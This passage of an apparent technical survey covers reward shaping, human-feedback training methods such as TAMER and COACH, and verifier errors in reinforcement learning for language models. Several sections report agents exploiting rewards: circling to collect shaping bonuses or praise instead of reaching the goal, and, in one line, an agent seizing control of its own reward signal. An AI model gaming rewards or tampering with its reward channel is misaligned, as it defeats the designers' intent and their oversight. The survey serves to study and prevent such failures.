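The shift worked less reliably when every step carried a penalty of 1. With γ = 0.95 and initial values of 0, cancelling that penalty meant lowering the potentials by 20, so any step that ended an episode gained about 20 in reward, even if the episode ended because time ran out. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, while in others it kept returning to the square where a previous episode had ended.

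Müller and Kudenko also use potentials that grow exponentially, which solves the problem of small improvements. On the 200-step path, raising 32 to the power of the old potential gives a new one that grows by about 1.75% per step. This exceeds the 1% lost to discounting, so every correct step earns a positive reward and every step back earns a negative one. Their tests with neural networks used this form too. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and each step costs 1, the predicted shift gave the best results over ten runs. These experiments all used Q-learning or its neural-network version, so they don't show how well shifts work with policy gradients.

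### The agent's own estimates as potentials

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a scale η, as the potential, so no one has to design one. The potential is updated as the estimate changes, and it adds no outside knowledge. If the agent underestimates a good state, it also receives too low a shaping reward for entering that state until the estimate improves.

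Adamczyk and colleagues added their shaping method to a deep Q-network, a neural-network form of Q-learning, and trained it on 40 Atari games with five runs per setting. The score improved by more than 10% on 21 games and fell on six. These counts use the best of six shaping scales for each game, chosen after the runs, so they overstate the gains to expect from a scale chosen in advance. The median score across games rose from about 45% to 60% of the human level, and a scale of about 2 worked best overall. Their convergence proof covers positive scales only up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at the γ of 0.99 used in these games, so the gains came from scales far outside the range it covers.

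### Straight lines, shortest paths and lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested shaping with PPO on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In both, the agent starts in one corner of a 9 by 9 grid and must reach the opposite corner through the only opening in a barrier. The barrier is a wall in one task and a line of lava in the other, and touching the lava ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, with less for slower routes, and the time limit is 324 steps. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 view of its surroundings.

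Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials based on the straight-line distance to the goal with potentials based on the shortest path around obstacles. Both were −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. A third reward was not potential-based, because it rewarded the agent for getting closer in a straight line but did not penalize it for moving away. They preregistered their main comparisons and did 160 runs, with 10 random seeds for each condition. The table shows the success rate averaged over training, with 1 as the maximum.

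| Extra reward | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Bonus without potential form | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

In the lava task, shortest-path potentials clearly beat straight-line ones with both view sizes (p = 0.014 and 0.010). They also beat training without shaping, though the difference was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and stronger with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Without shaping, the agent's main difficulty late in training was finding the opening, and the shortest-path potential leads directly through it. Straight-line potentials gave no clear gain in any setting. In the wall task with the smaller view, learning was significantly slower with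 them than without shaping (p = 0.002).

None of the 20 runs with the non-potential bonus learned either task. Moving back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time. Repeating this forever earns a discounted total of about 2.0, roughly as much as the agent can earn by reaching the goal.

The potential-based rewards made the agent walk into lava more often early in training. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. The potential of a final state must be 0, so stepping into lava there gives a shaping reward of +0.5, whereas the best step towards the goal gives only about +0.12. An agent that continues to the goal collects the same discounted total of shaping rewards, plus the task reward, but it has to learn this from experience.

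Shaping increased the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps. With the larger view, the share was 22.5% without shaping, 28.9% with shortest-path potentials and 53.3% with straight-line potentials. With the smaller view, the shares were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%, respectively. The shortest-path runs with the smaller view still learned much faster than runs without shaping, so frequent early deaths did not always mean slow learning.

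In one variant, Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the straight-line potential by 0.118 on squares next to lava. The opening is in the same line as the lava, so this also temporarily penalized the only route to the goal. The change had no measurable effect on learning speed, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava.

In the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with shortest-path shaping never learned and kept going in circles, while all ten runs without shaping learned. The cause is not known, but it may be that a negative potential gives a small positive reward for every step, even one that leaves the agent where it was. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal.

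To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potentials, which gave standing still a small penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, and loops were about as common as before. The shift also lowered the reward for the final step by 1, which weakened the signal at the goal. They suggest two other causes but did not test them. Rescaling the rewards may have interfered, or the critic may have been unable to learn the correct predictions from the smaller view. A critic trained with shaping has to predict the ordinary value minus the potential, and the potential depends on a position that the agent cannot always determine from what is nearby.

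These results come from two small tasks and one PPO configuration, which Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not tune for each condition. The shortest-path potential also uses the complete map, so some of its advantage may come from giving the agent information about the route that it could not otherwise observe. Khabibullaev and Dandekar added the shift test after seeing the loops, and ten runs are too few to settle the question.

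### Learning how much of the advice to use

All these methods apply the designer's advice in full. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, instead let the agent learn a weight for the extra reward in each state and for each action. The combined reward is

r(s,a) + z(s,a) f(s,a)

where r is the task reward, f the designer's extra reward and z the learned weight. Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy on the combined reward, and then the algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the task reward that the resulting policy earns. For the second step, it has to estimate how a change in a weight would have changed the policy. One of the paper's three methods does this by differentiating through the latest policy update.

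In the four-decision task, suppose a faulty rule again subtracts 1 for the right third choice, and the weight z on this penalty starts at 1. For an agent that gets the last decision right, the right third choice is worth 0.9 − z. Raising z makes this choice less likely after the next update, which lowers the task reward, so the algorithm reduces z. Once z is below 0.9, the agent starts to learn the right choice. If z falls below 0, the penalty becomes a bonus. The algorithm needs some successful episodes to learn to lower z, but designers often add shaping because success is rare.

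Hu and colleagues tested the method with PPO on a pole-balancing task and simulated robots. In the pole task, the only task reward was −1 when the pole fell, and the agent received an extra 0.1 for pushing in a helpful direction. Other tests used harmful extra rewards. Hu and colleagues report that the agents used helpful rewards well, learned to ignore harmful ones, and in some cases made harmful rewards useful by changing the weights. Bahrpeyma describes a 2023 extension that learns the reward function itself. That work also identified settings in which potential-based shaping makes performance substantially worse. Both approaches add a layer of optimization to ordinary training.

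### Requiring improvement on the task

Heuristic-enhanced policy optimization (HEPO) adjusts the balance between task and heuristic rewards with a single number. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, train two policies at the same time. One learns only from the heuristic rewards and serves as a reference. The main policy learns from

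(1 + α) × task reward + heuristic reward

and must earn at least as much task reward as the reference policy. If it earns less, α rises and the task reward gains weight. If it earns more, α falls. Each policy collects half of the data and both learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no more episodes than ordinary PPO.

Lee and colleagues argue that a guarantee about the best policy helps little when training data is limited. They compared seven methods on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five runs per task. The scores below exclude the top and bottom quarters of runs. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 1 to a policy trained only on the benchmark's carefully designed heuristic rewards.

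| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
| Task and heuristic rewards added together | 0.84 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.02 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

The low score for potential-based shaping partly reflects the choice of potential. Lee and colleagues used the heuristic reward itself, which was designed to reward each step, not to estimate how promising a state is. Jeon and colleagues did much the same, but their humanoid could already learn to run from the basic rewards, whereas Lee and colleagues' robots learned very little from the task reward alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that the invariance guarantee rarely holds in practice, but the guarantee concerns only which policy is best, so slow learning does not contradict it.

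Another experiment tested HEPO with poor heuristics. Twelve graduate students with varying experience wrote reward functions for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. With nine of the twelve functions, HEPO outperformed PPO trained on the heuristic alone. Overall, HEPO scored 0.94 and PPO scored 0.44. One function weighted its action penalty at 1, where the expert version used 7.5. With this function, PPO scored 0.30 and HEPO scored 1.68.

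Two other functions had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Every method scored 0 with them, including HEPO. The constraint does not help here because the reference policy never opens the cabinet, so the main policy can match it without opening the cabinet either. The same would happen with the penalty of 1 in the four-decision task. A policy trained only on that penalty would learn to avoid the right third choice and earn no task reward, so α would not rise. If α started at 0, the main policy would also learn to avoid that choice. HEPO can correct a badly weighted heuristic as long as the heuristic still leads to some success. It is not guaranteed to reach the best policy, and Lee and colleagues note that training two policies may need too much memory for large language models.

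### Reward functions written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the reward function. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 descriptions of nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks, then trained PPO agents with the code it produced.

Their review of the code found two common failures. One was reward flooding, in which the agent accumulates extra rewards without completing the task. Repeatable bonuses typically carry this risk, as with the soccer robot. A bonus the agent can earn only once avoids this accumulation, though it can still change which course of action is best. The other was that the model misunderstood the task's interface, such as the meaning of a field in the program's data. Rewards too weak to guide the agent were rarer and harder to identify.

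Some generated functions may also include stagnation penalties, which subtract reward when the agent makes no progress. Wang and colleagues say these terms lack a policy-invariance guarantee, but they did not diagnose them as a failure. Stagnation penalties could still easily become wrong penalties. In MiniGrid, turning, picking up a key and opening a door all leave the agent on the same square, so a penalty for staying in place would punish actions the task requires.

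To repair the functions, Wang and colleagues ran a short training trial of 500 episodes and checked the results for signs of failure. A high average reward with a low success rate, for instance, suggested flooding. They sent the code, the results and the diagnosis back to the language model, which could revise the function up to three times before full training.

In a task where the agent has to find a key in a corridor, success rose from 31.2% with the first version of the model-written shaping rewards to 86.7% after revision, but results varied widely between runs. In another task with a key and a locked door, agents trained with revised rewards succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for agents without any shaping. This comparison measures the combined effect of shaping and revision. On a small grid with lava, the model-written rewards lowered success from 64.4% without shaping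 to 38.2% with the first version and 54.4% after revision.

The diagnosis may contribute little to these gains. The prompts for the revised functions contained more guidance than the prompts for the first versions, and adding a fixed list of common failures to the prompt recovered much of the improvement. Wang and colleagues gave both prompts the same guidance and compared the resulting functions, using three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A control that generated several candidates, with the same number of model calls and training episodes, was also competitive. On robot running tasks, which have no simple measure of success, the original checks flagged failures that weren't there and led the language model to make unnecessary changes.

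## What a human trainer's negative signal means

A person can train an agent without writing a reward function by watching it and pressing one key for praise and another for criticism. Programs usually record these presses as +1 and −1. The −1 could mean at least three things: a reward to be added to later rewards, a label that marks the action as wrong in that state, or a comparison showing that the action is worse than what the agent now usually does.

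These readings lead to different updates. Suppose a robot makes three moves, choosing the first from two equally likely options, and the trainer responds with −1, +1 and +1. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 1, as in the four-decision task.

| Reading of the −1 | Calculation | New probability of the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71, used as the multiplier | 0.59 |
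| Label that is correct 80% of the time | odds fall from 1:1 to 1:4 | 0.20 |
| Comparison | −1, used as the multiplier | 0.38 |

Under the first reading, the criticised move becomes more likely because the later praise outweighs the criticism. Under the other two, which treat the −1 as a label or a comparison, the move becomes less likely. The label stays valid when the agent's policy changes, but the comparison goes out of date.

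### TAMER

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) wanted to let people without programming skills pass on what they know about a task. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict the trainer's signal for each action in each state, then picks the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up later signals, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects. In an early test that Knox and Stone described in *TAMER*, a Tetris agent cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer.

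People need time to react, so a signal often arrives after the agent has moved on. TAMER therefore divides each signal among recent actions in proportion to how likely each one is to have prompted it. For a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, a window from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the signal covers about 18 decisions. Each gets about an eighteenth of a −1 signal, and earlier decisions get none.

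A wrong penalty thus stays local, but it can still change which action the agent prefers. Suppose the predictions are stored in a table, and each new signal moves a prediction a fifth of the way towards it. The prediction is 0.5 for the good action and 0.3 for its alternative. One mistaken −1 lowers the good action's prediction to 0.2, so the agent switches to the alternative. If the trainer then gives the alternative a −1, its prediction drops to 0.04 and the agent switches back. If the trainer instead finds the alternative acceptable and praises it, the agent may never try the good action again.

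### Praise that keeps an agent from finishing

Ignoring later feedback amounts to using a discount factor of 0. Other early systems that learned from human feedback used values between 0.7 and 0.99, whereas systems with programmed rewards rarely use values below 0.9. Even the system that used 0.99 discounted heavily, because it took a step every 5 milliseconds and so gave feedback one second later a weight of only 0.13.

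Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, argued that low discount factors work better because people praise more than they criticise. Of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a car up a hill, 45 gave more total praise than criticism, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear 10 lines per game, yet their trainers gave more praise than criticism.

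An agent that sums this feedback may do best by never finishing, like the agents that collected shaping bonuses in loops. If it can walk in a circle that earns an average of 0.5 per step, circling forever is worth 50 at γ = 0.99. Reaching the goal is worth less, even if the trainer gives +10 for it, because the episode ends and no more praise follows. At γ = 0.9 the same circle is worth only 5, so an agent next to the goal would finish. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

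They first tested the idea with 19 models of trainers' feedback, built from sessions in which people taught TAMER agents the hill-climbing task. New agents then learned from each model with different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 ended with the worst possible score, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. However, the trainers had been responding to agents that maximized only immediate feedback, and might have behaved differently with agents that also took future feedback into account.

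A second experiment had 42 people train agents in a small maze, each with one of five discount factors (γ). Agents with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the goal five times than those with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference from γ = 0.7 was not significant. Trainers adapted, and at γ = 0.99 and above most gave more criticism than praise. One participant noticed that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 learned feedback models contained at least one loop with positive total feedback.

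Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, repeated the maze experiment, but reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start instead of ending the task, so the agent could still earn praise after reaching it. With 107 participants, success was roughly equal for all discount factors below 1.

Far-sighted agents also learned more about the purpose of the task. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route after training, 9 of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal. Only 1 of the 14 did so at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values.

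These agents recalculated the value of every square in the maze about 40 times per step, which would be impractical in a large task. A version that mainly updated nearby squares took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for the agents that updated every square. Knox and Stone suspect that praise raised the values of familiar squares above those of unexplored ones, which were still 0.

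### COACH and feedback that depends on the agent

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same signal whenever the agent takes it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption with online participants who trained a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise).

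The dog followed a script. In the first two episodes, a "bad" dog walked through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. The table gives the ratings for the first step of that episode.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
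| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to praise the step if it was an improvement and criticise it otherwise. Ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups (p < 0.01 for both).

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's average behaviour. Suppose a state offers three actions worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle action has an advantage of about +0.5 when the agent nearly always picks the worst action, but about −0.5 once it nearly always picks the best. The best action's own advantage shrinks towards 0 as the agent picks it more often. This would explain why trainers give less feedback over time, though fatigue may also contribute.

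The dog study shows that feedback depends on past behaviour, but not that it follows the advantage formula. If the ratings were true advantages, the detour should have scored about 0 for dogs that had always taken it, and lowest for dogs that had been good. The mean was lower for the "alright" dogs than for the good ones, though not significantly.

**The update.** If the trainer's signal f already estimates the advantage, a policy gradient method can use it directly and needs no critic. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), does this in two steps:

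- e ← λe + ∇log π(a|s)
- θ ← θ + αfe

Here e is an eligibility trace that is multiplied by λ at each step, so a −1 applies to an action k steps before the latest recorded one with weight λᵏ. The version for live training adds each action to the trace after a short delay to allow for the trainer's reaction time.

Suppose a trainer praises the middle action with +0.5 ten times while the agent is still performing badly, and later criticises it with −0.5 ten times. A model that averages these signals predicts 0 for that action. The best action also earns about 0 once it is a habit, so the model predicts about the same value for both. Knox and Stone recommend giving recent signals more weight, which reduces this problem. In COACH, which does not store a prediction for each action, early updates move the agent from the worst action towards the middle one, and later updates move it away from the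 middle one when a better action is available.

MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to perform five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds from camera images, with a feedback delay of six steps. The trainer could give −1, +1 or +4. For −1 and +1, λ was 0.95, so the weight on past actions halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, λ was 0.9999, which gave a half-life of almost four minutes. Strong praise could therefore reinforce a whole sequence of behaviour, while a mistaken −1 had little effect beyond the last second or two.

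The robot learned all five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined earlier lessons. One of the paper's authors did the training, and the paper reports no success rates over repeated runs, so the comparison is only a demonstration.

Another test showed how praise can act as a penalty. The trainer taught the TAMER robot to stay still near the ball by giving many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal. The robot also learned to move forward when only the cylinder was in view. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still and the trainer rewarded it once, but it then moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the model had predicted, so it lowered the prediction for staying below the one for moving. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

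### Which algorithms work with which feedback

Different trainers may give different kinds of feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed three: the task's immediate reward, a label of 1 for the action the trainer would have chosen and 0 for any other, and the advantage. They also proposed a variant called E-COACH, which sets λ to 1 and multiplies each signal by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began.

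| Algorithm | Immediate reward | Label of 1 or 0 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-COACH | Proof of convergence | Proof of convergence | Proof of convergence |
| Original COACH | May settle on the wrong policy | May settle on the wrong policy | Should converge |
| TAMER | Fails | Works with enough exploration | No proof; struggled in the test |
| Q-learning | Proof of convergence | Works | No proof; did well in the test |

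In a test on a 10 by 10 grid with ten runs per algorithm, TAMER failed with immediate rewards because it maximizes only the next reward. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback.

The proof for E-COACH rearranges the sum of its updates so that each action's gradient is multiplied by γᵗ and by the discounted feedback that follows. This is REINFORCE with the γᵗ factor that most code leaves out, and like other policy gradient methods, it may converge to a local optimum. If the feedback is each action's advantage, the later feedback averages to zero, because the policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero in every state. The eligibility trace, which applies later feedback to earlier actions, then adds noise without changing the expected update. A trainer's systematic mistakes don't average to zero, so the trace would apply them to earlier actions.

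Shah and colleagues say the original COACH behaves as if the discount factor γ were 1. In their example, going left is better when γ is above 0.6 and going right is better when it is below, so an agent that ignores the discount can choose wrongly. This criticism applies to COACH with λ = 1. With a lower λ, feedback that arrives k steps after an action has weight λᵏ, which gives the usual shortened policy gradient update with λ as the discount factor.

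The result for labels also has a limit, because its proof assumes that an agent following the trainer's policy earns 1 at every step forever. If the episode instead ends at the goal, an agent one step away earns 1 by finishing. At γ = 0.99, it could earn about 50 by stepping away and back forever, since every step back matches the trainer's policy. Marking wrong actions with −1 instead of 0 would remove this incentive, because the loop would then be worth about −0.5.

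### Policy shaping: feedback as fallible evidence

Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013, treats feedback as evidence about which action is right. As Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, it uses the trainer's labels directly as advice about the policy and does not convert them into rewards. (MacGlashan and colleagues also use the name for a trainer's habit of praising a mediocre action first and criticising it later, which is unrelated.)

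The effect of errors follows from Bayes' rule. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of times the trainer has praised an action minus the number of times the trainer has criticised it. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, and errors are independent, the probability that it is right is

Cᐃ / (Cᐃ + (1 − C)ᐃ)

where the raised triangle stands for the exponent Δ. If 95% of labels are correct, one mistaken criticism lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.05, and two later praises raise it to 0.95. If 80% are correct, the action needs three more praises than criticisms to pass 0.95. If only 55% are correct, it needs 15 more. Labels from an unreliable trainer therefore change the policy slowly, provided the agent has a good estimate of C.

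Repeated errors of the same kind are more dangerous. Participants in the dog study tended to praise the detour when the dog had been bad, even though a shorter permitted route existed. At C = 0.8, praising the detour five times would raise the probability that it is right to 0.999. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly object that policy shaping assumes feedback does not depend on the agent's current behaviour.

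### What is known about trainers' errors

Li and colleagues, who ran a TAMER study with 561 museum visitors, cite earlier experiments in which people gave plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. A mistaken signal late in training may therefore go uncorrected for a long time. To add another source of feedback, Li and colleagues trained a model to predict participants' key presses from their facial expressions. In simulation, an agent could learn from these predictions alone. Asking people to use their expressions made the predictions more accurate, but a misread face would still give the agent the wrong signal.

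Another option is to detect criticism in brain activity. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes a response that occurs within half a second of seeing an error and that scalp electrodes can record. The trainer does not have to press anything, but a program has to separate the response from overlapping brain activity before it can use the signal.

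The bias towards praise may also depend on what the agent looks like. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), 14 people watched recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. The robot had either a plain face or a cute one with large eyes. For each face, participants judged two successful attempts and two failures. The average ratio of praise to criticism was 1.71 for the plain face and 2.65 for the cute one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.061). Praise outweighed criticism on average with both faces, although half the attempts failed. Some of that praise may have been deserved, since a failed attempt can include good movements.

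Eggers and colleagues also tried to correct for the bias. Their version of TAMER compares the trainer's feedback with the task's reward and lowers the trainer's score for praising poor actions. If that score falls too far, the method randomly turns some praise into criticism. In a small grid game where two-thirds of the feedback was positive, this version earned more than ordinary TAMER, though its reward stayed below zero for all ten episodes. The tests were brief, and the method needs a task reward, which many people who train agents by hand do not have. Because it flips praise at random, it can also turn deserved praise into a wrong penalty.

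## Automatic checkers that reject correct answers

In mathematics and programming, a program can check an agent's answers in place of a human trainer. It gives feedback immediately and isn't affected by fatigue, but it also makes mistakes and tends to repeat them. Researchers studied faulty rewards in general before these checkers became common in language model training.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) separates the true reward from the reward that the agent observes. The agent must maximise the true reward while seeing only the observed one. Ordinary noise is easier to handle because it averages out, as in the Pong example, but a corrupted reward may be wrong on average. The causes of corruption range from a badly specified reward to an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal. The paper compares several ways of learning about rewards and concludes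 that learning from stories and semi-supervised reinforcement learning are the safest of them because of the structure of their feedback loops.

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) treats a case that has a solution. Let C(i,j) be the probability that the agent observes reward j when the true reward is Rᵢ. If the designer knows this table, called a confusion matrix, the algorithm can replace each observed reward j with a surrogate r̂ⱼ, chosen so that

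Σⱼ C(i,j) r̂ⱼ = Rᵢ

for every i. The surrogate then equals the true reward on average. For continuous rewards, the algorithm first sorts them into intervals. Finer intervals reduce the rounding error but give the algorithm a larger matrix to learn. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the model to continuous rewards and to errors that change which policy is best.

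### How often checkers reject correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a program can check. This program, called a verifier, compares each response with a stored answer or runs tests on the model's code, and usually returns 1 or 0. It can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive).

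Checkers built from fixed rules mostly produce false negatives, meaning they reject correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the stored answer is 1/3. These checkers may also reject a correct answer because of its formatting or because it is inside an explanatory sentence. Language models used as checkers are more prone to false positives, meaning they accept wrong answers. Cai and colleagues cite a study in which such models accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a promise to solve the problem step by step.

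The most quoted figure on false negatives comes from *TinyV* (2025), a paper that adds a small language model to the checking process. According to Cai and colleagues, more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected in one mathematics dataset were correct. They call this a false negative rate, but that term normally means the share of correct answers that were rejected, which can be very different. Suppose the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If the model solves 80% of the problems, the 38% figure means that the checker rejects about 15% of correct answers. If the model solves half of them, the checker rejects about 61%.

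*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) directly measured both error rates for three reward models, which are language models that score responses. It counted a positive score as acceptance.

| Reward model | Task | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | Mathematics | 32.4% | 21.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% |
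| RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 23.3% | 53% |

The wrong answers in the test set were made by changing numbers or adding bugs in correct ones. The checkers' error rates may not be the same on a model's own responses, because its mistakes and style differ from those in the test set.

### Penalties for overlong responses

Training systems also set a maximum response length, cut off any response that exceeds it, and by default penalise the truncated response. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, points out that this can penalise sound reasoning purely for its length.

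Suppose a model writes four responses to a hard question. One is correct and earns 1, two are wrong and earn 0, and one is truncated halfway through a sound proof and earns −1. GRPO, which compares each response with the mean of its group, gives the truncated response an advantage of −1.41 and the wrong ones 0, so training makes every token of the unfinished proof less likely.

DAPO's first remedy, overlong filtering, removes truncated responses from the loss, so they neither gain nor lose probability. In an ablation, the filter made training much more stable and improved accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). However, it also leaves a response unpenalized if it repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. The second remedy, soft overlong punishment, therefore adds a length-dependent penalty to the reward for correctness.

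If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, any length penalty below 1 keeps a long correct answer ahead of a short wrong one. But if all four responses in a group are correct and only one is penalized, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that response an advantage of −1.73, whether the penalty was 0.5 or 0.01. Even a slight preference for shorter answers then pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer.

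### Random errors weaken the signal

Let ρ₋ be the false negative rate and ρ₊ the false positive rate, and suppose that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ₋ on average and a wrong one ρ₊. The gap between them is

c = 1 − ρ₋ − ρ₊.

If a checker rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1. The gap is 0.6 instead of the 1 that a perfect checker would give, but correct answers still earn more. In the plain policy gradient, the false positive rate ρ₊ adds the same constant to every answer's expected reward, so like a baseline it has no effect on the average update. That update therefore points in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker and is 0.6 times as long.

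GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the checker's errors change. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the factor becomes c × σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ is that of the observed rewards. At the same error rates, the factor is 0.61 for a question the model solves 50% of the time, 0.39 for one it solves 5% of the time and 0.28 for one it solves 95% of the time. The signal shrinks most on easy questions because the checker's rejections of correct answers cause most of the variation in reward there.

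The effect on a single group can be much worse than the average. If all four responses are correct, a perfect checker gives them equal rewards and the model learns nothing. If the checker rejects one, that response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. When the errors are random, each response is equally likely to be rejected, so these updates cancel over time. On a hard question with a single correct response in the group, a false negative usually makes all the rewards 0, and the model loses its only chance to learn from that group.

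Random errors can also lower the final accuracy, because GRPO includes a term that holds the model close to a reference copy. El Mansouri and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which each round finds the best policy for GRPO's objective. The probability p of solving a question then changes from one round to the next by the rule

p ← 1 / (1 + [(1 − p₀)/p₀] exp(−c / (β σ̃)))

where p₀ is the reference model's success rate and β the weight of the term that holds the model back. (The full formula adds a small constant for numerical stability.) They prove that the noisy version settles at a lower success rate than the clean one, though still above p₀.

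For example, with p₀ = 0.2 and β = 1, p settles at 0.68 with a perfect checker and at 0.46 with the error rates above. The drop occurs mainly because the checker's errors weaken the reward relative to the β term. Lowering β to 0.6 brings p back to 0.65.

### Errors that depend on the form of the answer

Most real false negatives are systematic. A checker that does not treat 0.5 as equal to 1/2 will reject that answer every time, so more samples do not help.

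Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer written as a fraction but only 5% of those written as a decimal, and accepts 10% of wrong answers. If a fifth of the correct answers are decimals, the checker rejects 19% of correct answers overall. That is lower than the 30% in the random case, but a correct decimal receives an average reward of 0.05 and a wrong answer receives 0.10, so the update favours the wrong answer.

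The harm this does depends on what other answers the model can produce. A model that sometimes writes fractions will learn to always write them, which is pointless but leaves its answers correct, whereas one that writes only decimals will learn to prefer wrong answers to right ones. Similarly, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker errors, notes that a model cannot exploit false positives if it is too weak to produce the text that triggers them.

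### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for random errors. The backward correction applies the surrogate rewards of the 2018 paper to right and wrong answers:

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ₊) / (1 − ρ₋ − ρ₊)

where r̃ is the checker's reward. The forward correction leaves the reward alone and uses fixed multipliers in the policy gradient, ρ₋ for an accepted answer and ρ₋ − 1 for a rejected one. It needs only the false negative rate. The table shows both for ρ₋ = 0.3 and ρ₊ = 0.1.

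| Method | Accepted | Rejected | Average for a correct answer | Average for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Backward | 1.5 | −0.17 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.6 |

The backward correction restores the original gap of 1, but it becomes unstable when errors are frequent because a small denominator magnifies the noise. The forward correction keeps the gap at 0.6 but sets the average for correct answers to 0. This is equivalent to subtracting a constant baseline of 0.7, which does not change the average update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the choice of baseline still matters in practice, where batches are small and GRPO limits the size of each update.

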